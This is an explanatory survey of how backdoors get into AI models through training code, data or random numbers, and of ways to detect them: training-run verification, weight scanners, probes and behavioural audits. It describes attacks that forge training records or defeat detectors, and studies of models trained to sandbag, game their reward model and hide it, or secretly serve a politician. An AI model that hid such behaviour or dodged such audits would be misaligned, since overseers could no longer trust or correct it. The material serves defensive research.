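Ken Thompson explained this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, using the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. Programmers usually build a new version of a compiler with the old one. Thompson described changing a compiler so that it added a secret password of his own whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source could have seen this change.

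He then added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes into any new copy of itself that it compiled. After building this compiler once, he could delete all the malicious code from its source. The source code of both the compiler and the password program was then clean, but every compiler built with the compromised one would still contain both changes and would compromise every password program it compiled.

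Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect someone who builds it with untrusted tools. He added that his attack could have used another program that handles programs, or even the low-level code inside a processor, instead of the compiler. Two compilers can turn the same source file into different programs, so examining the source cannot show which program the user has. The argument about datasets has the same form, with the training pipeline in place of the compiler.

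David Wheeler gave a partial answer in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). He proposed building the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to build the same source again. If the build is reproducible and the suspect compiler matches its source, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler. The second compiler can have faults or even contain malicious code, as long as it doesn't contain the same attack.

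This makes Thompson's attack harder to carry out, but a developer would need an independent alternative for each of the several compilers that training software depends on, including those that produce code for graphics processors. Some of these compilers may have no practical alternative. Even if all the builds matched, an auditor would still need evidence that the training machines ran those programs and no others.

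## Can checking the training run supply the missing evidence?

An auditor can look for evidence of what the training machines do as they run, or later reconstruct what they did from records the trainer kept. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a check during the run that uses the computational graph a framework such as PyTorch builds to compute the gradients of each loss.

### Comparing the graph with a signed copy

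For honest training of the two-weight model, the graph contains one pass through the model and one squared error. The compromised code adds a second pass and a second error, so its graph is larger.

Under the proposal, an expert builds the graph from code they have checked and signs it, and the developer publishes the signed graph with the model's code. During training, a program compares the graph behind each loss with the signed copy. It must check every iteration, because a backdoor attack can succeed even if it runs in only some of them. The graphs must also match exactly, because counting loss functions would miss malicious code that does its extra calculations without calling a standard one.

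The first of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's two assumptions is that the attacker can change only the loss code and has no access to the optimiser or the training settings. If this is wrong, the graph can match throughout an attack. Setting w₂ to −2 before training starts doesn't change the graph. Neither does altering pictures in the augmentation code, because the graph lists the operations on the pictures, not the pictures themselves.

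The second assumption is that the signed graph is genuine and the attacker cannot tamper with it. If the expert builds the graph from compromised code without noticing, the signed copy will include the attacker's extra pass, and every comparison will succeed.

The researchers built a prototype and showed that the graph of a backdoored image classifier differed from the normal one. They said loss code could defeat the check by updating the model without changing the graph, but they knew of no efficient way to do this without making the model worse at its main task.

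### Repeating part of the run

An auditor can check more of the pipeline by repeating some of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *Proof-of-Learning* to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints and records the batches and settings used between them. A verifier then loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the result is close enough to the saved weights. In the original method, the verifier repeats the stretches where the weights changed most. Chan and colleagues, who consider using proof-of-learning to check what data a company trained on, point out that no method of choosing the stretches has a formal security guarantee.

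Jia and colleagues were mainly concerned with forgeries that take less computing than honest training. That makes sense for a thief who wants to claim a model without paying to train one, but someone hiding a backdoor might be willing to use more computing than the original run did. They could train a backdoored model and then hand over a false transcript (the record of checkpoints, data and settings) in which clean data appears to produce the same weights.

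Researchers soon found ways to forge transcripts. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presents attacks by a forger who knows the final weights and can modify the training data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examines transcripts that pass verification even though they contain at least one update that honest training could not have produced. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successful forgery makes the same model seem both to have been trained on certain records and not to have been trained on them.

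### Deriving the order from the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a stricter protocol, intended to resist forgers with plenty of computing power. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer hashes every record, adds a random number of its choice to the list of hashes, and hashes the whole list to get a seed.
2. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the records. The trainer holds back the last records in that order for testing.
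3. The trainer runs the training and saves the weights at regular intervals, at least twice in each pass through the data.
4. The trainer gives the verifier the records, code, settings and saved weights. The verifier recalculates the seed and checks the starting weights against it.
5. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment, meaning the training between two checkpoints, and notes any that look suspicious.
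6. The verifier retrains the suspicious segments and some others chosen at random, and compares the results with the saved weights.

The seed commits the trainer to the dataset. Changing one bit of one record changes the seed, which produces unrelated starting weights and a different data order. This makes it hard to design a record that pushes the weights in a useful direction, because the forger doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches that record. It also limits attacks on the order of the data, although the tests that take little compute can only show whether the trainer used a record in the right segment. To detect a changed order within a segment, the verifier has to retrain that segment.

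The cheap tests rely on the fact that a model temporarily fits the records it has just seen better than similar records it hasn't seen. The protocol measures this effect for a record d and a checkpoint W as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out records} - L(d, W)$$

If the trainer used d in a segment, M should jump between the checkpoints at the start and end of that segment. A made-up checkpoint won't show these jumps for the records that supposedly produced it.

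After retraining a segment, the verifier divides the distance between the new weights and the saved ones by the average distance that the two versions moved:

$$\text{error}_i = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

Here W is a saved checkpoint and Ŵ is the verifier's version. The segment passes if the error is below a set tolerance.

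In the two-weight model, suppose a segment is a single update from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.5. The attacker's code averages the losses on the stored record and the invented input and reaches (0, −0.25). A verifier with honest code reaches (0.5, 0). The two results are 0.56 apart, and the updates moved the weights by 0.375 on average. Dividing the first number by the second gives an error of about 1.5, compared with 0 for an exact match.

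### What the experiments showed

Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens in 18,000 updates and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, dividing the run into 18 segments. They then simulated several kinds of cheating.

In one attack, the transcript switched from one training run to another partway through. The weights jumped at the switch, and the model showed no sign of having memorised the data it had supposedly just seen. In another attack, the trainer invented checkpoints by blending two real ones. The researchers could choose blends that made the loss on held-out text look normal, but the blended checkpoints failed the memorisation tests. The tests also consistently distinguished honest segments from ones in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the records.

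Extra data was harder to detect. The researchers added undeclared text to one segment, either 50% more from the same source or 5% more from a collection of computer code. The memorisation tests missed it because the verifier could not test records that had not been declared. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining the segment exposed the discrepancy in both cases.

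The tests that don't involve retraining use about 1.3% as much compute as the training run if the verifier samples 1% of the records. Retraining one of the 18 segments would add another 5.6%.

Choi and colleagues say that the protocol would miss small additions of data and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors. Souly and colleagues backdoored their models with 250 documents, which contain about 420,000 tokens. That is less than one batch in the GPT-2 run, which has 491,520 tokens, and each segment has 1,000 batches. The protocol could also miss small changes made directly to the weights, or false statements about the learning rate. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the trainer can't commit to data that the model hasn't produced yet.

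The researchers did not simulate an attack on the loss code. If such an attack alters every batch, retraining should detect it more easily than it would detect a few hundred extra documents, as long as the verifier retrains with uncompromised code.

### How many segments to retrain

The sampling formula for poisoned records also applies to segments. If an attacker altered 1% of them, a verifier who retrains 100 at random has a 63% chance of including at least one altered segment, and a verifier who retrains 300 has a 95% chance:

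$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63, \qquad 1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

Retraining randomly chosen segments is more likely to catch an attack that lasts longer. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an ImageNet classifier from scratch, their code attacked only about the last third of the run. Ten random segments would include at least one from that third about 98% of the time. But if the attacker altered only one of 10,000 segments, retraining 300 would find it 3% of the time.

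The computing and storage needed depend on how finely the checkpoints divide the run. If there are 10,000 segments, retraining 300 takes 3% of the original computing. But 10,000 checkpoints of a model with 13 billion weights take up 260 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and repeating the updates may also require saving the optimiser's running averages, which often take up more space than the weights.

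The attacker must not know which segments the verifier will pick, so the trainer should publish hashes of all the checkpoints before the verifier chooses. Even then, the checkpoints come from the trainer's own software. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a more independent source of evidence, as part of a plan for governments to check that developers follow rules on large training runs. Firmware on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, and the developer would later have to show an inspector what training produced it. This would make it harder to submit a transcript of a different run, but the verifier would have to trust the firmware.

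All these percentages assume that retraining exposes any altered segment it covers. In practice, the verifier must first decide how much difference to tolerate.

### Why honest runs give different weights

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation with fractional numbers, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504, and then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first should give −65,503, but the format can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

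GPUs divide long sums among thousands of small tasks, and different types of GPU divide them differently. In another example from Badash and colleagues, a short calculation whose exact answer is 0.002 gives 0.0020 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0 on another. Requesting higher precision may help less than a developer expects. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that recent NVIDIA GPUs typically round the inputs of nominally 32-bit matrix multiplications to about three decimal digits, unless the developer turns this off.

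Small differences between training runs grow over thousands of updates. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings on three types of GPU, and the models' weights still drifted apart. A verifier therefore has to accept some difference between honest runs, which a forger can exploit. Srivastava and colleagues cite this tolerance as a reason attackers have fooled methods that compare weights.

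One method removes the differences between GPUs' results. The trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. This usually gives the same number on every GPU, but sometimes a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds it up and another rounds it down. The trainer logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor copies those choices where necessary.

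Honest runs then produce identical weights, so the two sides can compare hashes instead of distances. Each side arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree, in which a single hash at the top depends on all the others. If the top hashes differ, the two sides work down the trees to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 18,000 checkpoints, this takes about 15 comparisons.

The method gave exact matches across all three types of GPU, both for training an image classifier with 23 million weights from scratch and for fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding logs for the image classifier took up at least 91 megabytes per update, or about 7 terabytes for the full run of 100 passes through the data. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged choices per update.

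The auditor copies the trainer's choices, which might give a dishonest trainer some control over the auditor's result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this control isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because each choice is between two neighbouring numbers and few of the choices matter. They leave a full analysis to later work.

Other researchers have tried to avoid keeping such logs. *Verde* (2025) supplies versions of common operations that give identical results on different GPUs and slow large matrix multiplications by less than 30%. Its method of settling disputes at least doubles the total computation, because at least two parties must run the same program. *TAO* (2025) allows small differences in results up to a limit set for each operation, so a dispute is settled by checking whether a single operation exceeded its limit.

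Badash and colleagues leave the original run unchanged and simulate the GPU on an ordinary processor. Their simulators matched the GPU's output bit for bit in 100,000 random matrix multiplications. They have not yet repeated a whole model's training this way, and they say that simulating operations such as attention, which is central to language models, needs further work.

### Signed statements and mathematical proofs

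Hardware attestation lets an auditor check which program ran without repeating the run. Some chips, including NVIDIA's H100, a GPU used for training AI models, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the program loaded there and signs the hash with a secret key. An auditor can then compare the signed hash with the hash of the declared program. The attestation covers the training data only if the attested program also hashes each file it reads.

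Srivastava and colleagues mention two drawbacks. Training in a protected environment is slower, and an attacker who extracts the key from even one GPU can destroy the whole guarantee, since anyone with the key can sign false statements.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip's secret key. With one, a trainer could prove that a declared algorithm turned a particular dataset into a particular set of weights, without revealing the data or the weights. The auditor can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes far more computation than the training did.

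*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with several earlier ones. The last column of the table shows why the time for the largest model is misleading.

| System | Type of model | Weights | Time to produce the proof | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression, a simple classifier | 1,000 | 10 minutes | Training |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours | Training with added privacy noise |
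| ZKAudit | Image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes | One update |
| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes | One update |
| zkLLMPoT | Language model | 13 billion | 2.2 minutes | The finished model's loss on chosen text |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 450,000 updates, as many as in the ImageNet run described earlier, would take more than 12 years. Fine-tuning is more practical to prove if the trainer freezes the original model and trains only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 16.8 seconds per update for one adapter and 31.2 seconds for a larger one. At those speeds, proving 10,000 updates would take about two days for the smaller adapter and three and a half for the larger. A laptop could check the final proof in 0.18 seconds. But a proof of these updates would not reveal a backdoor already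 in the frozen weights.

To avoid the computation needed to prove each update, Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove the finished model's loss on text the auditor chooses. The trainer must commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so it cannot swap in another model or tune the model to the test. But a backdoored model's loss on ordinary text can be almost normal, so the model would probably pass unless the auditor happened to choose text containing the trigger. The reported times are estimates that the researchers made by adding up measurements of separate operations on artificial inputs.

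### When the declared code is malicious

Retraining, attestation and proofs of training can support the claim that the declared procedure produced this model from these records, but none of them shows that the procedure is safe.

Suppose the code that the trainer hands over includes the attacker's extra loss term. A verifier who runs it on the two-weight model from (0, 0) will reach (0, −0.25), the same weights as in the transcript, so the error will be 0. Attestation will correctly report that the malicious program ran, and a zero-knowledge proof will correctly show that its updates produced the backdoored weights.

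A compromised library causes the same problem even if the developer is honest. To keep numerical differences small, a verifier will want to use the same software versions as the trainer. If one of those packages is malicious, the verifier will install it too, and a closer copy of the trainer's setup will reproduce the attack more faithfully.

These methods are therefore most useful against someone who declares one procedure and runs another. An outside company that promises standard training but secretly adds a loss term would fail a check that uses honest code. An attacker who changed the software on the training machines but could not reach the verifier's copy would also fail, but one whose change is in the official source code would pass.

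Checking the run still makes code review more valuable, because it ties the reviewed code to the finished model. A saved transcript also preserves the exact code, so investigators can examine it again if the model later behaves strangely.

### Retraining with independent software

An auditor could look for malicious code in the declared software by having a second team write its own version. The team would work from a written description of the loss, augmentation and other steps, and use a different framework and libraries. It would then train a model on the audited data and compare it with the original.

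This resembles Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, in which a second round of compiling removes the innocent differences between two honest compilers, so the final files should match exactly. Training has no such second round because a trained model doesn't train a new copy of itself, so the innocent differences between models remain.

Those differences can be large. Srivastava and colleagues report that models trained on different GPUs can have similar overall accuracy yet make very different predictions, and that changing the order of the data makes models differ even more. Comparing weights is especially unhelpful if the models started from different random weights. Choi and colleagues point out that swapping a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged. A single layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million equivalent arrangements.

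Comparing outputs avoids this problem, but a backdoor with a rare trigger would be hard to notice. Suppose two clean models would disagree on 5% of inputs, and one input in 10,000 contains the trigger. In a million inputs, the auditor would find about 50,000 disagreements that would occur without a backdoor and at most about 100 caused by it. If none of the test inputs contained the trigger, the backdoor would cause no disagreements.

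Full retraining also at least doubles the computing cost, not counting the second team's work. Choi and colleagues reject it as a routine check because a government that repeated every training run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Retraining is more realistic for small models, or for a short fine-tuning run whose starting weights the auditor already trusts.

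For larger models, the auditor could compare individual updates. Both versions of the software would start from the same saved weights and process the same batch, so their gradients should differ only by small rounding errors. The attacker's extra loss term changes the two-weight model's first gradient far more than rounding could. Comparing 1,000 of the ImageNet run's 450,000 updates would take about 0.2% of the computing used in the original run.

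The auditor would also have to make the random choices match. This can be difficult even within one framework. Srivastava and colleagues had to write their own dropout code because a PyTorch function gave different results for long inputs even when the seed was the same. The auditor could copy the random choices from the trainer's log, but if an attacker had manipulated them, both runs would contain the attack. It is safer to generate the choices from a seed that the trainer committed to before the run, using a method both teams agreed on.

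The second version is useful only if the attacker hasn't compromised it too. Different frameworks often rely on the same NVIDIA libraries for matrix multiplication, so malicious code in those libraries could affect both versions in the same way. Using another manufacturer's chips would remove that shared dependency, but it would also add more differences unrelated to an attack.

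## Can tests of the finished model reveal the compromise?

The training-time attacks described earlier all change the final weights. In the two-weight model, w₂ ends up at −2 whether the attacker changes the loss code, sets the starting weights or adds a poisoned record to the dataset. Someone who tests the finished model therefore doesn't need to know which method the attacker used, or to trust the training code or the trainer's account of the run.

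Testers need to know that they have the same weights that people will use. They also need a separate check for malicious code shipped with them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for the weights and leaves that code to ordinary malware scanners. The harder problem is that testers don't know what the trigger is.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

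*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has planted a backdoor that approves any loan after a tiny change to the application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell this trick to applicants.

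Like other held-out records, the bank's test cases will rarely contain the trigger. If one application in a million contained the trigger, a test on 10,000 applications would include one about 1% of the time. Even then, the bank would see only one mistake on top of the roughly 1,000 that a classifier with 90% accuracy would make.

Guessing the trigger works no better. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, so testers have to narrow the search, and every way of narrowing it relies on an assumption about what a backdoor looks like.

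### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. For an image classifier, the tester picks a label and searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to pictures of other things. Neural Cleanse (2019) repeats this search for every label and flags any label that needs an unusually small change.

In the two-weight model, for example, both versions output 1 on the clean input (1, 0). A tester has to lower x₁ by 2 to get −1 from the honest version. The trigger, which raises x₂ by only 1, is enough to get −1 from the compromised version.

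The search assumes that the trigger is small and works on almost any input. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees, as one of the augmentation attacks does, changes most of its pixels. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also report that their loss-computation attack could evade the detectors published at the time.

Text makes the search harder, because a tester can't change a word by a small amount and see whether the output moves in the right direction. Microsoft's scanner narrows the search with three regularities that its researchers found in backdoored language models:

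- The models tend to memorise the text that planted the backdoor. When the researchers prompted them with the special markers that normally begin a chat, the models often reproduced fragments of that text, including the trigger.
- A trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model handles the trigger almost separately from the other words, and its output becomes much less random.
- Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole. In some models, a single token was enough.

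The scanner collects memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how well they fit these patterns. It only has to run the model, which takes much less computing than training it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. The scanner was less reliable when the backdoor's output varied, as when a trigger makes a model write insecure code. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

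The scanner might also help against a code-level attacker. The model still trains on the invented inputs and may memorise them, even though they never reach the stored dataset. If the scanner recovered a passage that planted a backdoor but appeared nowhere in the audited data, the developer would have a strong reason to inspect the code. This is an inference, and the approach would fail against an attack that trains on no triggered inputs.

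Sampling text from a model doesn't always reveal its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was an obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. The experiment tested only this idea and not the whole scanner, but the scanner can't rank a string it never collects.

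*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. In 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models, the top-ranked token always came from the trigger phrase. The method did worse on eight models trained to defeat it. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but other tokens displaced it in the overall ranking. Khilar explains the remaining failure but does not fix it.

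False alarms limit some of the other new scanners. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a developer who rejected every flagged model would have rejected all 22.

*TokenScanner* (2026) examines adapters for image generators. Its scanner caught 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. If one adapter in 100 had a backdoor, only about 8% of the flagged adapters would be backdoored. But the scanner also lists likely triggers, and the real one was among the first five 99.4% of the time. A tester could try those five, which makes false alarms much easier to rule out.

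### Looking at internal activity

A tester can also examine the model's internal activity while it runs. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into many separate features, which people can often interpret.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so finding one would not always tell a developer how to disable the backdoor. The researchers also knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it.

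Probes can sometimes detect triggered misbehaviour even if they were trained without the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes tests on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. Probes scored above 99% at telling the misbehaviour from normal operation, where guessing would score 50%. Some of these probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not include the trigger. But a probe can raise an alarm only when the model receives a triggered input, so it may be most useful as a monitor after release, when an attacker might supply the trigger.

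These methods rely on the hidden behaviour having a recognisable internal pattern that harmless behaviour doesn't produce. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* against a red team at the UK AI Security Institute that was trying to defeat it. The red team fine-tuned five models, two of which performed below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. This is a backdoor in reverse, because the trigger switches normal behaviour on. The other three models were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers.

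The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the two underperforming models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. The probes pointed to deception in one underperforming model, but the odd habits also triggered them. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. The exact score means little because the test involved one blue team and five models, but developers should be cautious about any detector that nobody has tried to fool.

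### Auditing behaviour

An automated behavioural audit uses one AI model to question another. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, turns each short instruction it is given into a long conversation with the model under test, then scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. This approach relies on one of these conversations coming close enough to the trigger to set off the hidden behaviour.

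In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well such audits work. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, to have one hidden behaviour each. There were 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

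| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than chat alone. Tools that used a model's internals helped with some models, but none did as well overall as these three.

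The results depended heavily on how the researchers had taught the behaviour. Continuing raw text succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, probably because this tool makes a model produce text like those documents. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

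One of the 14 behaviours works much like a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confessing.

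All 56 models had something to find, and the investigator knew it, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the investigator would accuse a clean model. Such false accusations were the blue team's main problem in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues.

### What access to the training data adds

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of human auditors then looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three teams found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

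Searching the training data helped teams find the objective, as did sparse autoencoders and tests of the model's behaviour. But the three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so comparing them with the one that failed can't show how much the data alone contributed. If the attack had been in the training code, the stored data would hold no trace of the objective, and the teams would have had to find it from the model.

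### A hidden loyalty that black-box tests missed

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) compared tests of a model with a check of its training data. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open language model, to secretly serve a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even if that meant violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

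The training set had 60,237 artificial conversations. Some showed the disloyal behaviour. In others, the user's views or the politician did not match the trigger and the model refused to help, which kept the behaviour narrow. On 200 new conversations that should have triggered it, the behaviour appeared 70.0% of the time in the models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and 69.5% of the time in the model with 7 billion. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views did not match, and in at most 1% where the politician was someone else.

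Lamerton and Roger then tried five fixed black-box techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, supplied the first words of its answer, supplied the first words of a private plan, had it continue text outside the chat format, and had it write both sides of a conversation. They used each technique 30 times on each model at several levels of knowledge.

At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives; at the second, that they can have secret loyalties; and at the third, also what kind of user would activate this model's loyalty. None of the five techniques detected anything in any model at these levels. Thirty failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10% for a single technique, but all five gave the same result. When the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending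 on the technique and the model.

Petri did little better. The auditor's scores for the trained and original models were mostly similar until it knew both the politician and the activating views. When it knew both, human reviewers found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of the audits of the trained models. But they also found loyal-looking answers in 70% of the audits of the smallest original model, which had no such loyalty.

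An auditor could instead test a list of possible beneficiaries and compare the results. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a secret loyalty is easier to defend against than some other hidden goals because it favours a specific person or group. But testing 100 possible beneficiaries under each of 50 possible activating conditions, with 20 audits per combination, would require 100,000 audits.

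Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones at three poison rates and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture. They drew 100 random conversations from each mixture and had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poison rate | How often the loyalty activated | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
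|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

A conversation with the highest rating was roughly 6 to 11 times as likely to be poisoned as one chosen at random, and the researchers note that finding one poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation. But the five black-box techniques detected the loyalty in these models at most 3.3% of the time, even when the auditor knew who the politician was.

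The percentages in the last column are shares of the flagged conversations, not of all the poisoned ones. A random sample of 100 would average about 12, 6 or 3 poisoned conversations, so the screen probably gave its highest rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations. These counts are very small, and the poison was far more plentiful than in the 250-document attacks. Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler poison might escape this kind of screening altogether.

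Suppose malicious training code supplied the same conversations in memory while the stored dataset contained only the ordinary ones. The experiments did not test this case, but their results suggest that the model could learn the same loyalty and that the black-box techniques would have the same difficulty detecting it. The data screen, which worked best in the experiments, would find nothing because it would check only the clean conversations in the stored dataset.

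This would be harder to arrange than the image backdoors of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. Their code could create a triggered picture by changing a few pixels, but this attacker's code would have to contain, generate or download thousands of conversations, which would give a code reviewer or network monitor more to notice. A simple trigger would need less data. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model to respond to one fixed sentence with a set phrase, the backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples.

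### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The failures so far might only mean that current tests are poor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some models, better tests would not help. They define a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing:

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1]\right| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

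Here h is a model from honest training, h̃ is a backdoored one, and A is any test that outputs 1 when it reports a backdoor. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the problem's size. The right-hand side shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. The test can only send inputs to the model in the black-box version of the definition, but it receives the complete weights in the white-box version.

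Their black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the classifier's answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A tester who could inspect the model's internals might still notice the extra component, which the researchers did not try to disguise.

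The white-box construction uses a simpler type of model, based on random Fourier features:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The training program draws the numbers g and b at random and never changes them. It uses the data only to set the output weights w. The sign of the sum gives the model's yes-or-no answer.

The attacker replaces the random draw with one that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can make a small change to an input that shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81, and cos(2π × 0.6) is about −0.81. When every term changes sign, so does the sum, and the model gives the opposite answer.

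Finding the pattern would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers think these problems are hard enough, even for quantum computers, to base new encryption on them. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit, but it relies on a different problem being hard.

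The attacker trains on exactly the data the customer supplied, runs the declared algorithm, and tampers only with the source of the random numbers. A dataset audit would not catch this, and neither would a proof that the right algorithm ran on the right data, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from. Inspecting the random numbers afterwards doesn't help, because the proof of undetectability holds even if the attacker reveals them.

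No efficient test of the model can find this attack, but a check on the training run may prevent it fairly easily. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together, in which case only one party needs to be honest. Choi and colleagues' protocol derives the starting weights from a hash of the dataset, which would also leave the attacker little freedom to choose them.

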